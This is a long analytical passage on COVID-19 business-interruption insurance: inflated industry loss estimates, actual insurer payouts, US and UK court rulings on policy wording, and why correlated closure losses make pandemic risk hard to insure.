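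The policy's terms may reduce the claim further. Civil-authority cover typically starts after a 72-hour waiting period and ends three or four weeks later, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation. If the restaurant could claim only under this cover, it would receive at most four weeks' losses, or about $42,000 of the $90,000. Gron and Tsvetkov acknowledge in a footnote that their calculation from APCIA's range ignores deductibles, limits, policy language and coinsurance (a clause that cuts the payment to a firm with too little cover).

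Demand would also have fallen without any order. AlixPartners quotes a press report that more than a million people left Beijing during SARS, and that restaurants, shops and hotels shut all over the city. If fear of infection had already cut the restaurant's sales by 60%, and it had reduced its food and hourly wages to match, it would have been losing $17,000 a month while open. An insurer could subtract that loss from the $35,000 of continuing expenses, reducing the claim from $45,000 a month to $18,000. The owner would argue that the loss should be measured against a year without a pandemic. Which baseline applies depends on the wording of the policy, or of the bill that overrides it.

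Government support could also make an owner's loss smaller than the lost output. In the spring of 2020 Congress set aside $350 billion for forgivable loans to small businesses, about one month of losses at APCIA's rate. A forgiven loan that covers a restaurant's wages and rent does not restore its output, but it removes much of the owner's loss. It is less clear whether an insurer could have deducted the loan from a claim.

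These effects all make lost output an overestimate of claims, but other businesses' gains reduce lost output without reducing claims. If the diners spend $60,000 of their usual $100,000 a month at the supermarket instead, output falls by only $40,000. The restaurant has still lost $45,000, and its insurer cannot collect anything from the supermarket. In March 2020 retail sales fell by 6.2%, but clothing shops lost half their trade, so the overall fall would have been a poor guide to their claims.

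Even regulators mistook APCIA's figures for lost revenue. NAIC (2020), a report on the first months of the pandemic, described the $255–431 billion as "business revenue losses". If yearly sales averaged $2 million per firm, as APCIA assumed, closing 60–90% of six million firms would cost them $600–900 billion in revenue a month, a little over twice APCIA's range.

### The insurers' reply

APCIA stood by its numbers. Its president, David Sampson, agreed that they were "eye-popping" but told Reuters that the pandemic was unprecedented in scale. The insurers' better answer to Leverty was that they had estimated the cost of pending state bills, which would have overridden the policy terms he relied on.

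ALIRT Insurance Research sorted the bills of early April into three types. Some required insurers to pay regardless of what the policy said. Others widened the definition of property damage to include a virus. In most of the six states it looked at, insurers would have had to pay first and could then have sought reimbursement from a state fund. Under the first type the exclusions no longer matter, so the second row of the table applies and claims rise from millions or a few billions to more than $100 billion a month. Reimbursement would have offset some of this, but an insurer waiting months for the state's money could still have run out of cash. AM Best thought insurers would probably pass the states' charges for reimbursement on to their customers, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Best's Commentary* (2020).

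The reply does not justify APCIA's whole estimate. It gives no reason to include firms that had no policy to rewrite, or to assume that 90% of small firms had closed. A law could also cancel the virus exclusion without cancelling a policy's limit or waiting period.

The insurers' legal argument also weakened the estimate. In its lobbying material, APCIA called the Washington, D.C., plan unconstitutional. The US Constitution bars states from interfering substantially with existing contracts, with limited exceptions, and the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation counted this among the reasons none of the bills had taken effect by July 2021. If courts would probably have struck the bills down, insurers' expected losses from them were much smaller than the cost of obeying them, though a lobbyist can sensibly argue that a law would be both ruinous and invalid.

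Insurers had not expected claims to be the main danger of a pandemic. Richter and Wilson (2020), in *Covid-19*, compared events with a scenario based on SARS and the 1918 influenza, in which insurers lose more from falling markets than from claims. They found that insurers also lost more from markets than from claims in 2020. According to them, insurers were surprised by the damage to the wider economy and by the challenge to the exclusions and property-damage terms in business-interruption policies.

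## What insurers paid and what the courts decided

By October 2020, forecasts of what insurers would pay were far below the potential losses APCIA had described in April, when its range for American small firms started at $255 billion for a single month. Schanz and colleagues cited the reinsurer Swiss Re, which put the midpoint of published estimates at about $55 billion worldwide for all kinds of insurance. Their own estimate for business interruption was $20–40 billion.

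Schanz and colleagues estimated $20–40 billion by scaling up an American figure. The broker Willis Towers Watson expected American claims of $10–20 billion, including cancelled events and an allowance for claims that courts, regulators or lawmakers might force insurers to pay. The United States accounts for about a third of the world's commercial property premiums, so tripling the figure would give $30–60 billion. Schanz and colleagues went lower, partly because they assumed that fewer firms elsewhere had the cover. Their estimate is rough, and it overstates what ordinary business-interruption policies would pay because it includes event cancellation.

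### The worldwide total

By June 2021 insurers and reinsurers had reported $37.4 billion of pandemic losses and reserves, according to Reinsurance News' *COVID-19 insurer & reinsurer loss reports*. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, headed the list with almost $5 billion. The total leaves out companies that published no figures, and it may count some claims twice, once at the insurer and again at its reinsurer. In January 2022 the broker Howden put the losses at $44 billion, which made the pandemic the third most expensive catastrophe insurers had faced, as Claims Journal's *COVID-19 Loss of $44B Is 3rd Largest Catastrophe Cost to Insurers* (2022) reports. Howden thought early projections of more than $100 billion now looked "improbable".

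That $44 billion is about 1% of the output the World Bank expected the world to lose in 2020, and less than 3% of the $1.6 trillion of capital that property and casualty insurers held worldwide. Swiss Re, which had some of the largest losses, expected to lose about $1.1 billion overall in the first half of 2020. Its solvency ratio, which measures capital against risk, still stayed above its 220% target, according to Insurance Journal.

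Many of these sums began as forecasts. An insurer sets money aside as a *reserve* when it expects a claim, sometimes before the customer has reported it. By the end of August 2020, the reinsurer Scor had paid €3 million of the €248 million it had reserved for property and casualty claims, according to The Insurer's *Covid-19 disclosures lower than expected but credit and casualty claims remain uncertain*. At Lloyd's, 80% of the $3.1 billion reserved by mid-2020 was for claims that nobody had yet reported.

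Some of the early reserves proved too low. Swiss Re's total rose from $2.5 billion in mid-2020 to $4.5 billion in April 2021. By contrast, Chubb (2020), a large commercial insurer, announced $1.365 billion of pandemic losses in July 2020, and Reinsurance News listed its total as $1.378 billion a year later. By the third quarter of 2021 the increases had nearly stopped. S&P Global (2021) reported that Munich Re had added €4 million for property and casualty claims and Swiss Re $52 million, excluding its corporate insurance arm. The $44 billion is therefore probably close to the final cost, though it is an estimate rather than a record of payments.

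Closed businesses received only part of what insurers lost in the pandemic. Chubb's losses included liability insurance for company directors, workers' compensation and $107 million of credit insurance. About $500 million of Swiss Re's losses in the first half of 2020 fell outside its property and casualty businesses, probably in life and health insurance.

In June 2020, Milliman's *Themes emerging from Q1 2020 earnings releases for non-life insurance companies* (2020) reported a forecast of $40–80 billion from the research firm Dowling Partners. The forecast assumed that neither courts nor governments would override the wording of business-interruption policies. They mostly did not, and the outcome was near the bottom of the forecast range.

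### Cover that insurers had sold for pandemics

Some customers did have insurance that was meant to pay in a pandemic. Event-cancellation insurance pays an organiser's costs, and often its expected profit, when something beyond its control stops a concert or a trade fair. It doesn't require physical damage, and some organisers were covered for infectious disease. Schanz and colleagues, writing for the industry, list event cancellation alongside life and health insurance as areas where insurers promptly paid legitimate pandemic claims. Cancelled events were also among the first large pandemic costs, and made up most of the $476 million that Swiss Re booked in the first quarter of 2020.

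An insurer can work out in advance the most it could owe for cancelled events, because each event has a date and each policy has a limit. The organiser of a cancelled trade fair loses money once, whereas a closed restaurant loses more every month. David Flandro, Howden's head of analytics, told Claims Journal that there was "only so much event cancellation coverage out there" and that $40 billion was close to exhausting what insurers had underwritten. By his account, the total stopped rising because insurers had sold little cover that a pandemic could trigger.

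PathogenRX, the pandemic policy that few firms had bought, would have similarly protected the income of ordinary businesses. Schanz and colleagues treat the lack of buyers as a clear sign of weak demand. They suggest that firms underestimated how likely a pandemic was, how fast a virus would spread and how long governments would keep businesses shut. Some firms may also have expected the state to rescue them, and Congress soon did so in part with forgivable loans.

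Poor sales of PathogenRX help to explain why so few firms had cover in 2020, but insurers might not have been able to supply it to everyone who went without. If a million firms had each bought $90,000 of cover, the amount the imaginary restaurant lost in two months, insurers would have promised $90 billion against a single event, about twice what they lost in the whole pandemic.

### "Direct physical loss" in the American courts

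Most American businesses that closed could claim only on an ordinary property policy. By the end of February 2022, policyholders had filed about 2,227 suits over pandemic losses, 1,974 of them involving business interruption, according to a University of Pennsylvania law school tracker cited by Claims Journal (2022). The true number was higher, because nobody had a good system for finding cases in state courts, as Baker (2021) warned in *Update on Dismissals and Answers in the Covid Business Interruption Coverage Cases*. Insurers had nearly 8 million policies in force, or about 3,600 for every suit on the tracker. Some suits covered many businesses, but the great majority of owners never went to court.

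The suits mostly depended on whether "direct physical loss of or damage to property" included losing the use of an undamaged building. Owners argued from the word "or" that "loss" must mean something different from "damage". Insurers pointed to the clause that sets how long cover lasts, in most policies until the owner has repaired or replaced the property. A closure that leaves nothing to repair has no obvious end under that clause, which suggests that its drafters had only physical harm in mind.

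At first the virus exclusion made a large difference. In October 2020 Baker counted 45 rulings on insurers' requests to dismiss suits. Judges granted 24 of 29 requests when the policy had a virus exclusion, but only 7 of 16 when it did not.

The federal appeals courts then took most of that advantage away. In 2021 the Eighth Circuit, the first to decide the question, ruled that a policyholder must show "some physicality to the loss or damage of property". Nearly every other federal appeals court agreed, according to the law review article *Companion Case Briefs* (Campbell, 2025). Under that reading, a closed restaurant has no claim even if its policy never mentions viruses.

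Insurers had also moved many of the cases into federal court. In January 2021 the Pennsylvania tracker listed 1,099 federal suits, and 358 of them had begun in state courts, which policyholders traditionally find more favorable. State law still applied, because it governs insurance contracts, but federal judges often interpreted the policies before the state's own supreme court had.

By May 2022 policyholders had filed 1,376 federal suits. Law360's *COVID-19 Map* (2022) reports that judges had dismissed 515 of them and decided another 130 for insurers without a trial, together 47% of the total. Policyholders had dropped 237 more, and about a third were still undecided. In the only federal case to reach trial, a Missouri jury found for the insurer. Judges dismiss some suits on technical grounds without rejecting the claim itself. In Baker's count of February 2021, judges had dismissed 142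 business-interruption cases, 113 of them on the merits.

Policyholders did somewhat better in state courts. In 2022 they won at the Vermont Supreme Court and before appeal panels in Louisiana, Pennsylvania and California (Zigterman, 2023, *The Biggest COVID-19 Business Interruption Rulings Of 2022*). Insurers' lawyers called these decisions rare or procedural. In 2024 Pennsylvania's supreme court reversed the Pennsylvania decision, which involved a dental practice. It held that coverage required some physical alteration to the property that made repair or replacement necessary.

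Campbell counts two state supreme courts that accepted that a virus can cause physical loss or damage, twelve that rejected it, and seven that sent cases back without taking a position. The Cincinnati Insurance companies, defendants in many of the suits, claimed support from "nearly 20 state supreme courts and all 11 federal appellate courts" in a statement to Carrier Management (2024). Campbell's twelve and seven add up to 19, so Cincinnati may have counted courts that never decided the question. Either way, policyholders lost in most of the states whose highest court did decide it.

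### Two rulings in North Carolina

North Carolina is the other state that Campbell counts as siding with policyholders. In December 2024 its supreme court decided two cases on the same day, one brought by sixteen restaurants and bars against Cincinnati and the other by Cato, a clothing retailer with more than 1,300 stores, against Zurich American. The restaurants and bars won and Cato lost, although the same orders from the governor had closed or restricted businesses in both cases and the two policies promised to cover lost income in almost the same terms.

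Cincinnati had not defined "direct physical loss". The court found both sides' readings reasonable, and under a long-standing rule, courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it. Cincinnati's restoration clause also differed from the usual one. The court read it as allowing up to twelve months of cover even if the owner had nothing to rebuild, which weakened the insurer's best argument. Cincinnati's policy had no virus exclusion, although more than 80% of business-interruption policies had one. The policy covered every cause it did not exclude, so the court thought a reasonable customer would expect it to cover a virus.

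The court accepted that Cato too had suffered a physical loss. But Zurich's policy excluded "contamination" and defined the word to include any virus, so Cato lost. The two outcomes therefore differed because of an exclusion, not because of what had happened to the businesses.

Some insurers gained little from their wins elsewhere because their policies already excluded viruses. Cincinnati needed those wins because, according to Baker, it did not normally put virus exclusions in its policies. What it owed in every state therefore depended on the meaning of "physical loss."

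Robinson Cole's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025), which the law firm wrote for insurers, argues that the restaurants' victory will cost the industry little. Property policies in North Carolina generally give customers two or three years to sue, and most of those deadlines have passed. The total cost will probably be small, but the ruling still matters for some firms. In September 2026 a federal judge followed it and ruled for four Durham businesses against their insurer, according to Mealey's *Judge Rules For Durham, N.C. Restaurants As To Liability In COVID-19 Coverage* (2026). The judge also found that the insurer had acted in bad faith and used unfair trade practices. In its own suit, Cato had sought triple damages for unfair practices, so an insurer that loses on this point may owe much more than the original claim.

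### The British test case

British insurers had sold many policies with extensions that paid out even without physical damage. Disease clauses paid when an infectious disease occurred within a set distance of the premises, often 25 miles. Access clauses paid when the authorities restricted the use of the premises because of a nearby emergency. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how insurers treat their customers, brought a test case to have the courts interpret a range of these wordings at once.

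One such access clause appears in the UK Supreme Court's *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others (Appellants) v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe* (2026). The clause covered government action that prevented or hindered the use of the premises after "danger or disturbance" within one mile. The British insurers agreed that a single case of COVID-19 counted as danger or disturbance. The standard American civil-authority clause has a similar radius but requires property damage.

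In the test case, the insurers raised a different objection, about causation. Suppose a pub had one infected customer living nearby. The government closed pubs across the country because of infections everywhere, and it would have closed this one even if that customer had stayed healthy. Under the "but for" test, the local case caused the pub's loss only if the loss would not have happened without it. The loss would have happened anyway, so the insurer would owe nothing. Insurers could make the same argument about every other pub, and no policy would pay even though the infections together had plainly caused the closures.

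The Supreme Court rejected that test in January 2021. It reasoned that every case of the disease was an equally effective cause of the national restrictions, so a policyholder only had to show at least one case within the area named in the policy. A radius normally protects an insurer by limiting how many customers can claim for one outbreak. After the ruling it offered much less protection, because the virus had reached most of the country by the time of the national closures.

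Insurers and policyholders then disagreed about whether insurers could deduct furlough payments from claims. Furlough was the British scheme that reimbursed employers for much of the wages of staff they kept on but told not to work. If the imaginary restaurant had kept its hourly staff during the closure, their $25,000 of monthly wages would have become a continuing expense, and its claim would have risen from $45,000 a month to $70,000. Suppose the government reimbursed $20,000 of those wages. If the insurer may deduct that money, it owes $50,000 a month, and the two payments together exactly cover the restaurant's loss. If it may not, the restaurant collects $90,000 a month for a loss of $70,000.

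In April 2026 the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that insurers could deduct furlough payments. The owners of hotels, racecourses and other businesses had argued that they would have received furlough money even without a nearby case of COVID-19, so the insured event had not caused the saving. The judges held that savings must follow the same rule as losses, and the owners could claim for losses only because the court had rejected this kind of reasoning in the test case. Insurers had deducted about £1 billion for furlough from the claims they paid, according to *Supreme Court Judgment in Business Interruption Insurance Appeal*, by the barristers' chambers 3VB. If the court had ruled the other way, insurers might have owed that amount as well, roughly 3% of Howden's worldwide total.

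### How much depended on the wording

The cases show how differently insurers could fare after similar closures.

| Policy | What the policy required | Virus excluded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati's, in most states that ruled | Physical loss or damage | No | Insurer owed nothing |
| Cincinnati's, in North Carolina | Physical loss or damage | No | Insurer had to pay |
| Zurich's policy for Cato | Physical loss or damage | Yes, as "contamination" | Insurer owed nothing |
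| British access clause | Official restrictions after danger or disturbance within a mile | No exclusion applied | Insurer had to pay, less furlough money |

Insurers avoided most of the loss because of how their policies were worded, but the outcome also depended on how courts read that wording. Cincinnati both won and lost on much the same phrase. Campbell rejects the suspicion that judges read the phrase narrowly because they feared bankrupting the industry, partly because the insurers' loss estimates were inflated. That reason is weak, because an inflated estimate could still have worried judges. Better evidence comes from Pennsylvania's supreme court, which ruled for the insurer in 2024, when nobody still expected pandemic claims to exhaust insurers' capital, and said it had relied on the policy's language.

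If courts had read the policies more favorably to policyholders, small firms without a virus exclusion could have claimed $35–59 billion for two months of closure. That might have doubled the worldwide total, but American insurers had enough capital to pay it. Large firms would have added to the bill. Major League Baseball and its 30 clubs, for example, sued over a policy whose limit for a single occurrence exceeded Chubb's entire pandemic loss. The limit was more than $1.6 billion, according to a post by Jordan Einstein on Baker's tracker.

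Virus exclusions did more than the courts to protect insurers from the largest losses, and insurers have strengthened them since. Some began redrafting their policies within months of the first closures, and Campbell thinks virus exclusions are now probably universal. Limited capital had already shaped cover before the solvency warnings of 2020. Schanz and colleagues explain that insurers excluded pandemics from business-interruption cover because they could not have absorbed the losses.

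## Why losses that strike together defeat pooling

Insurance against kitchen fires works because most restaurants have no fire in a given year, so their premiums cover the losses of the few that do. When one order closes every restaurant, they all lose income at once, and adding customers does almost nothing to spread the insurer's risk.

A short formula shows how the benefit disappears. Suppose an insurer covers n firms whose yearly losses all have the same *variance*, s², which measures how far a loss tends to stray from its average. Any two firms' losses also have the same *correlation*, r, which is 0 if the losses are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the total loss is then n terms of s², one per firm, plus n(n − 1) terms of r·s² for the links between firms. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per firm:

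s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As the insurer sells more policies, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r doesn't change, so the variance can't fall below r·s².

If fires are independent, r is 0 and the variance is s²/n, so the insurer can make the average loss as steady as it likes by selling more policies. If r is 1, a million policies are as risky per dollar of cover as one policy. With a million policies, even an r of 0.01 makes the *standard deviation* of the average loss (the square root of its variance) 100 times what it would be if losses were independent. At that r, the standard deviation is already within 5% of its minimum at 1,000 policies, so selling more barely helps. The formula applies to losses from any shared cause, including a fault in an AI model that many firms use.

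### The same average loss at nine times the price

Suppose a million firms each buy $100,000 of cover, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing the full amount. Claims average $1 billion a year whether the cause is fire or a government closure. If the fires are independent, about 10,000 firms claim in an average year and about 10,256 in a 1-in-200 bad year. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital for such a year. If the cause is a government closure, all million firms claim in the same year, which happens about once in 100 years, and none claim in other years.

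| | Independent fires | One closure for all |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $1.026 billion | $100 billion |
| Capital needed above the average | $26 million | $99 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $2 million | $7.9 billion |
| Premium per firm, before expenses | $1,002 | $8,920 |

The 8% is an assumption about the annual return investors want for putting their money at risk. At 5%, the closure premium would be about six times the expected loss instead of nine.

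In this example every closed firm loses the same $100,000. The length of a real closure is uncertain, and a longer one raises every firm's loss. Schanz, in *Public-Private Solutions to Pandemic Risk*, attributes the prohibitive need for capital to correlation in both the frequency and the severity of losses. Suppose half of all fires cost a firm $50,000 and the other half $150,000. Short and long repairs average out, so the capital the insurer needs rises only from $26 million to about $29 million. If closures vary by the same amounts, each one costs either every firm $50,000 or every firm $150,000, and the capital needed rises from $99 billion to $149 billion.

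A single value of r can also mislead, because portfolios with the same r can have very different worst losses. *Special issue "Covid-19"* (Muermann and Rothschild, 2020) describes pandemic risks as "highly and non-linearly dependent". Two insurers could each have a million of these policies and an r of about 0.01. One works where the chance of fire is 2% in dry years and zero in wet ones, so its claims never go much above $2 billion. The other has independent fires, plus a closure once in 10,000 years that costs it $100 billion. Fifty years of the second insurer's claims would almost certainly include no closure, and so would show no correlation.

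Few firms would pay $8,920 a year for a 1% chance of collecting $100,000. Schanz and colleagues expect the charge for pandemic risk to be so large that even very cautious buyers would rather go uninsured. An insurer could hold less capital and charge less, but its customers would then have reason to doubt that it could pay their claims. In the model of *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015), customers who know that their claims are correlated may buy less insurance when the price falls, presumably because an insurer that charges less holds less capital. The market can then reach an equilibrium with no insurance.

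Collecting the money after the loss doesn't solve the problem either. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* raises the option of assessment insurance, in which the insurer charges its members once it knows how large the loss is. That works if most members are unharmed. After a closure that hit all million firms, each would have to pay $100,000 to receive $100,000.

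Gründl, Guxha and colleagues (2021), in *Insurability of pandemic risks*, reached a milder conclusion by starting from market prices. They designed a hypothetical policy that pays small businesses for lost revenue, or their workers for lost wages, each month of a pandemic. They used 2020 data from American counties to estimate how those losses rise with infections. In the market for policies exposed to natural disasters, they found that a 10% rise in *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst years, was associated with a 1.5% rise in the markup, measured as premiums divided by claims and expenses. When they priced their policy the same way, its markup was in the top 20% of those that insurers charge for natural catastrophes, which is expensive but comparable to policies that insurers do sell.

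Gründl and colleagues' estimate may well be too low because, as they acknowledge, losses accumulate far less in the natural-catastrophe market than in a pandemic. But unlike the million-firm example, it reflects the capital that insurers already hold against hurricanes and earthquakes. The same capital can also back some pandemic cover, provided the disasters don't happen at the same time, so a modest amount of pandemic cover might need little new money. They conclude that private insurers can cover some pandemic losses but not losses on the scale of 2020.

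### Average cost and timing

The average cost of pandemics, $113–150 billion a year, is less than a tenth of what property and casualty insurers already collect worldwide, so businesses could probably afford it. Having the money available when a pandemic comes is harder.

If insurers charged exactly the average annual cost and saved the premiums in a fund, it would take 30 to 40 years to reach $4.5 trillion. If a pandemic is equally likely every year, there is a 22–29% chance of one in the first ten years and a 64% chance of one before the fund is full. If it came in the first year, the fund would cover about 3% of the losses.

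Insurers would need almost $4.4 trillion of capital on top of the first year's premiums, nearly three times what they have. At 8%, that capital would cost about $350 billion a year. Adding the expected pandemic loss of $113–150 billion a year would bring the total premium to $460–500 billion, or three to four times the expected loss. The multiple would be about nine if pandemics came once a century, but the industry's experts expect them more often. These figures are based on lost output, which overstates what insurers would owe, but smaller claims would reduce the expected loss and the capital in proportion and leave the multiple unchanged.

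Spreading the loss over many years would help a great deal, because pandemics in different decades are closer to independent than closures in the same month. If the million firms all have to close together once a century on average, the 1-in-200 outcome over 50 years is three closures, which cost $300 billion. That is $6 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion the insurer must be ready to pay in any one year if it can't spread the loss.

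An insurer could try to pool losses over time by borrowing after a pandemic and repaying the debt from later premiums. But its customers could leave for a new insurer that had no debt and charged less, and lenders would know this in advance. A government avoids this problem because it can tax people whether or not they want to stay in the scheme. Hartwig, Niehaus and Qiu (2020), in *Insurance for economic losses caused by pandemics*, therefore conclude that pooling over time needs much less capital than pooling across policyholders but probably requires a government.

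Gründl and colleagues tested a scheme that spreads the losses on their hypothetical policy over 50 years. It halved the expected shortfall, which was still substantially larger than in the natural-catastrophe market. Every participating insurer would have to buy the scheme's reinsurance. Gründl and colleagues list insurers entering and leaving the market among the practical difficulties. For example, an insurer that joined just after a pandemic would have to help pay for losses on policies it never sold.

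### Sharing the loss among insurers and countries

Cummins, Doherty and Lo show in *Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?* that an insurance industry can pay the most when each insurer uses reinsurance to carry a proportionate share of all the industry's losses. The industry then pays as if it were one company, because no insurer fails while another has money to spare.

Real insurers fall short of this. Cummins and colleagues estimated from 1997 accounts that American property and casualty insurers, which then had more than $300 billion of capital, could pay at least 92.8% of the losses from a $100 billion hurricane or earthquake. The rest would go unpaid because the losses would fall heavily on some companies, many of which would fail. Dionne and Desjardins (2022), in *A Re-examination of the U.S. Insurance Market's Capacity to Pay Catastrophe Losses*, repeated the analysis and found that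 insurers could have paid 98% of a $200 billion loss in 2020, up from 81% in 1997.

A hurricane ends within days, but the claims from a closure keep growing, so those results suggest at most that insurers could have managed a single month of closure. Without the exclusions, small firms with cover might have claimed $102–172 billion a month. Reinsurance also helps less when a loss is already widespread. It helps most when one insurer has far more claims than the others, and it can't make more money available than the whole industry has. Dionne and Desjardins put the world's reinsurance capital at $660 billion in 2021, about 15% of the output that the World Bank expected the world to lose in 2020.

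Insurers sometimes refuse to share catastrophe risks even when sharing would work. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, show how this can happen when extreme losses are fairly likely and an insurer's owners can lose no more than they put in. Suppose each insurer has $10 billion of capital and a separate 10% chance of a $35 billion loss, so that on its own it has a 10% chance of failing. If two insurers split their losses equally, either loss costs each of them $17.5 billion and ruins both, so the chance of failure rises to 19%. With three insurers it is 27%. With twenty, each loss costs a member $1.75 billion, and the chance of failure falls to about 1%. All twenty would be safer together, but the first two or three to join would be worse off, so nobody starts. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency might have to coordinate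 them.

A coordinator would not fix the market for pandemic cover, because pooling makes the twenty insurers safer only when disasters strike them separately. If one event strikes all twenty, each loses $35 billion whether or not they share losses, and the chance of failure stays at 10%. The trap may explain why cover is scarce for earthquakes, which insurers could pay for together. But losses from a global closure could exceed their combined capital even if they cooperated perfectly.

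Insurers normally manage losses from local disasters by spreading risk across regions. A reinsurer that covers hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan seldom pays for both in one year. Richter and Wilson point out that spreading risk this way helps much less in a pandemic, because a virus can reach most of the world within months. Schanz and colleagues compare past catastrophes, and the last row of this table adds the World Bank's output forecast and Howden's count of insured losses.

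| Event | Duration | Economic loss | Insured loss | Share insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | Days | $164 billion | $76 billion | 46% |
| September 11 attacks | Days | $80 billion | $40 billion | 50% |
| Fukushima nuclear accident | Weeks or longer | $214 billion | $36 billion | 17% |
| COVID-19 | Months or longer | $4.5 trillion | $44 billion | 1% |

Size only partly explains the differences. The Fukushima loss was larger than the Katrina loss, but insurers paid less than half as much. Still, each of the first three disasters was concentrated in one country, so premiums and capital from the rest of the world were available to help pay.

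Investors outside the insurance industry can also take on catastrophe risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which pay a high rate of interest but lose their value if, for example, a large enough hurricane strikes. Dionne and Desjardins explain that investors like these bonds because hurricanes have little connection to the stock market. A pandemic bond would be less attractive because it would lose money in the same months as its owner's shares. Schanz and colleagues accept that capital markets could in principle absorb some pandemic losses, but think COVID-19 has cast doubt on the idea.

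Countries could also form a pool, but Paula Jarzabkowski, who studies disaster insurance, doubts that this would work for a pandemic, according to ANZIIF's *Investigating risk pooling to insure against pandemics*. Such pools cover risks that their members understand in the same way, such as floods. In a pandemic, each government decides for itself what to close, so a country with short closures could end up paying for a neighbour's long ones.

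### What fell together in 2020

In May 2020 Lloyd's expected insurers worldwide to pay about $107 billion in pandemic claims and lose another $96 billion on their investments, which would make investments almost half of the total loss. Its announcement, *COVID-19 will see historic losses across the global insurance industry*, compared the claims with those of 2005 and 2017, which each had three large hurricanes, but noted that hurricanes are "geographically contained" and last hours or days.

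Neither loss was that large. Howden later counted $44 billion in claims. Lloyd's own investments earned £2.3 billion in 2020, a return of 2.9%, down from 4.8% in 2019. Lloyd's still made a pre-tax loss of £0.9 billion, but its net resources rose from £30.6 billion to £33.9 billion, presumably because its members put in new capital.

Insurers' investments fell as businesses closed, and at Lloyd's they had more than recovered by the end of the year. But an insurer that owed large sums in April would have had to sell shares and bonds at low prices and would have missed the recovery. The correlation between claims and investment losses is therefore most dangerous for policies that pay quickly, which is the kind a closed restaurant needs.

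Other kinds of insurance became cheaper to provide. People drove much less during the closures, so insurers paid for fewer car accidents. The Geneva Association's *In the pandemic, insurers can absorb customer health and life claims* (2020) mentions reduced premiums among the ways insurers helped customers. Insurers would be unlikely to have offered these if claims had risen in every kind of insurance. Lloyd's accounts show pandemic claims of £3.4 billion after reinsurance, or 13.3% of premiums, but routine claims fell from 57.3% of premiums to 51.9%. That fall saved Lloyd's about £1.4 billion, or 40% of the pandemic cost, though some of it could reflect higher prices instead of fewer claims.

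Life insurance is a harder test, because a pandemic makes deaths more correlated. Schanz and colleagues cite a standard scenario in which about 500,000 Americans die and life insurers lose $15 billion, about 3% of their capital. In a repeat of the 1918 influenza, with 1.9 million extra deaths, life insurers would lose about a quarter of their capital, and only a few more would be at risk of failing. More than a million Americans eventually died of COVID-19. In September 2021, BIS's *Vaccinating insurers against pandemics* reported that insurers in general had not faced significant solvency problems from the extra deaths.

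Life insurers can bear this correlation because so few of their customers claim. Even in the 1918 scenario, only five in every 1,000 insured people die of the disease, whereas a closure order can give a large share of businesses a claim in the same week. Many life insurers also sell annuities, which pay people an income for as long as they live, so earlier deaths save them money. The number of hospital beds limits claims on health insurers. In many countries, health insurers paid out less than usual in the early months of the pandemic because patients put off routine treatment.

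Some kinds of losses fell during the pandemic, and many businesses stayed open. Around 30% of small American firms reported closing temporarily in the spring of 2020. But having fewer closures barely lowers the price of pandemic cover relative to the expected loss. If a closure hits 30% of the million firms, the expected loss falls from $1 billion to $300 million a year and the capital falls from $99 billion to $29.7 billion. The premium is still nine times the expected loss, because every claim still arrives in the same year. The savings on car accidents and routine claims help more, but only if the same insurer sells those policies, and they are small beside the losses that APCIA described.

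### Berliner's criteria and the closures that governments chose

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner proposed nine criteria that a risk should meet before insurers cover it, one of which concerns correlation between losses. Researchers still use these criteria, and Schanz and colleagues applied them to pandemic business interruption.

| Criterion | What it requires | The problem with pandemic closures |
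|---|---|---|
| Independence | Losses happen by chance and separately | One deliberate decision closes a whole economy |
| Maximum loss | The worst event does not ruin the insurer | Claims could ruin the whole pool |
| Average loss | A typical event costs a moderate amount | Only strict limits and exclusions keep it moderate |
| Number of risks | The insurer covers many separate risks | The economy behaves like a single risk |
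| Information | Buyers have no large hidden advantage and stay careful | The most exposed firms buy the most cover, and insured firms may take less care |
| Premium | The price covers costs and buyers can afford it | No such price exists |
| Limits | Buyers accept the cap on what they can collect | Cover without physical damage is complicated to define |
| Public policy | The cover serves the public interest | Governments might make the cover compulsory |
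| Law | The law allows the cover | Governments might rewrite the rules in a crisis |

Schanz and colleagues judge that six of Berliner's nine insurability criteria present insurmountable barriers, and in Berliner's scheme a risk is uninsurable if it fails even one. The count makes the case look stronger than it is, because several of the failures have the same cause. Because losses are not independent, the insurer effectively has one risk instead of many. It therefore needs a great deal of capital, which makes the premium too high.

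Each of the million firms has a 1% chance of loss in both versions of the example, so the closure policy is expensive because of the capital the insurer must hold. Schanz and colleagues also make a mistake about premiums when they write that the probability of loss is very high because a pandemic threatens most policyholders at the same time.

Some of the other barriers depend on how much cover the insurer sells, and Berliner himself wrote that the limits of insurability "cannot be defined, but only analysed". If each of the million firms bought $5,000 of closure cover instead of $100,000, the worst year would cost $5 billion, which a large industry can pay. The premium would still be nine times the expected loss if insurers had to hold separate capital for this cover, and $5,000 might not keep a restaurant in business. But insurers sold limited pandemic cover to organisers of concerts and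 trade fairs, and they survived paying the claims.

More importantly, governments chose the closures. Businesses' losses depended on how well prepared a country was, when officials acted, which trades they shut, when they relaxed the rules and how much support they paid. Schanz and colleagues conclude that insurers can't estimate such losses, partly because no earlier pandemic had led to closures like these. That objection is weaker now because Gründl and colleagues had data from 2020. Governments may also respond more predictably next time. Schanz and colleagues suggest that a "play book" for future pandemics could greatly reduce the losses.

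Closure orders are hard to insure because one decision can produce millions of claims. A deliberate cause does not always make a risk uninsurable. Terrorists choose their targets, but insurers paid about half of the economic loss from the September 11 attacks. A restaurant owner has no more control over a governor's order than over a burglar.

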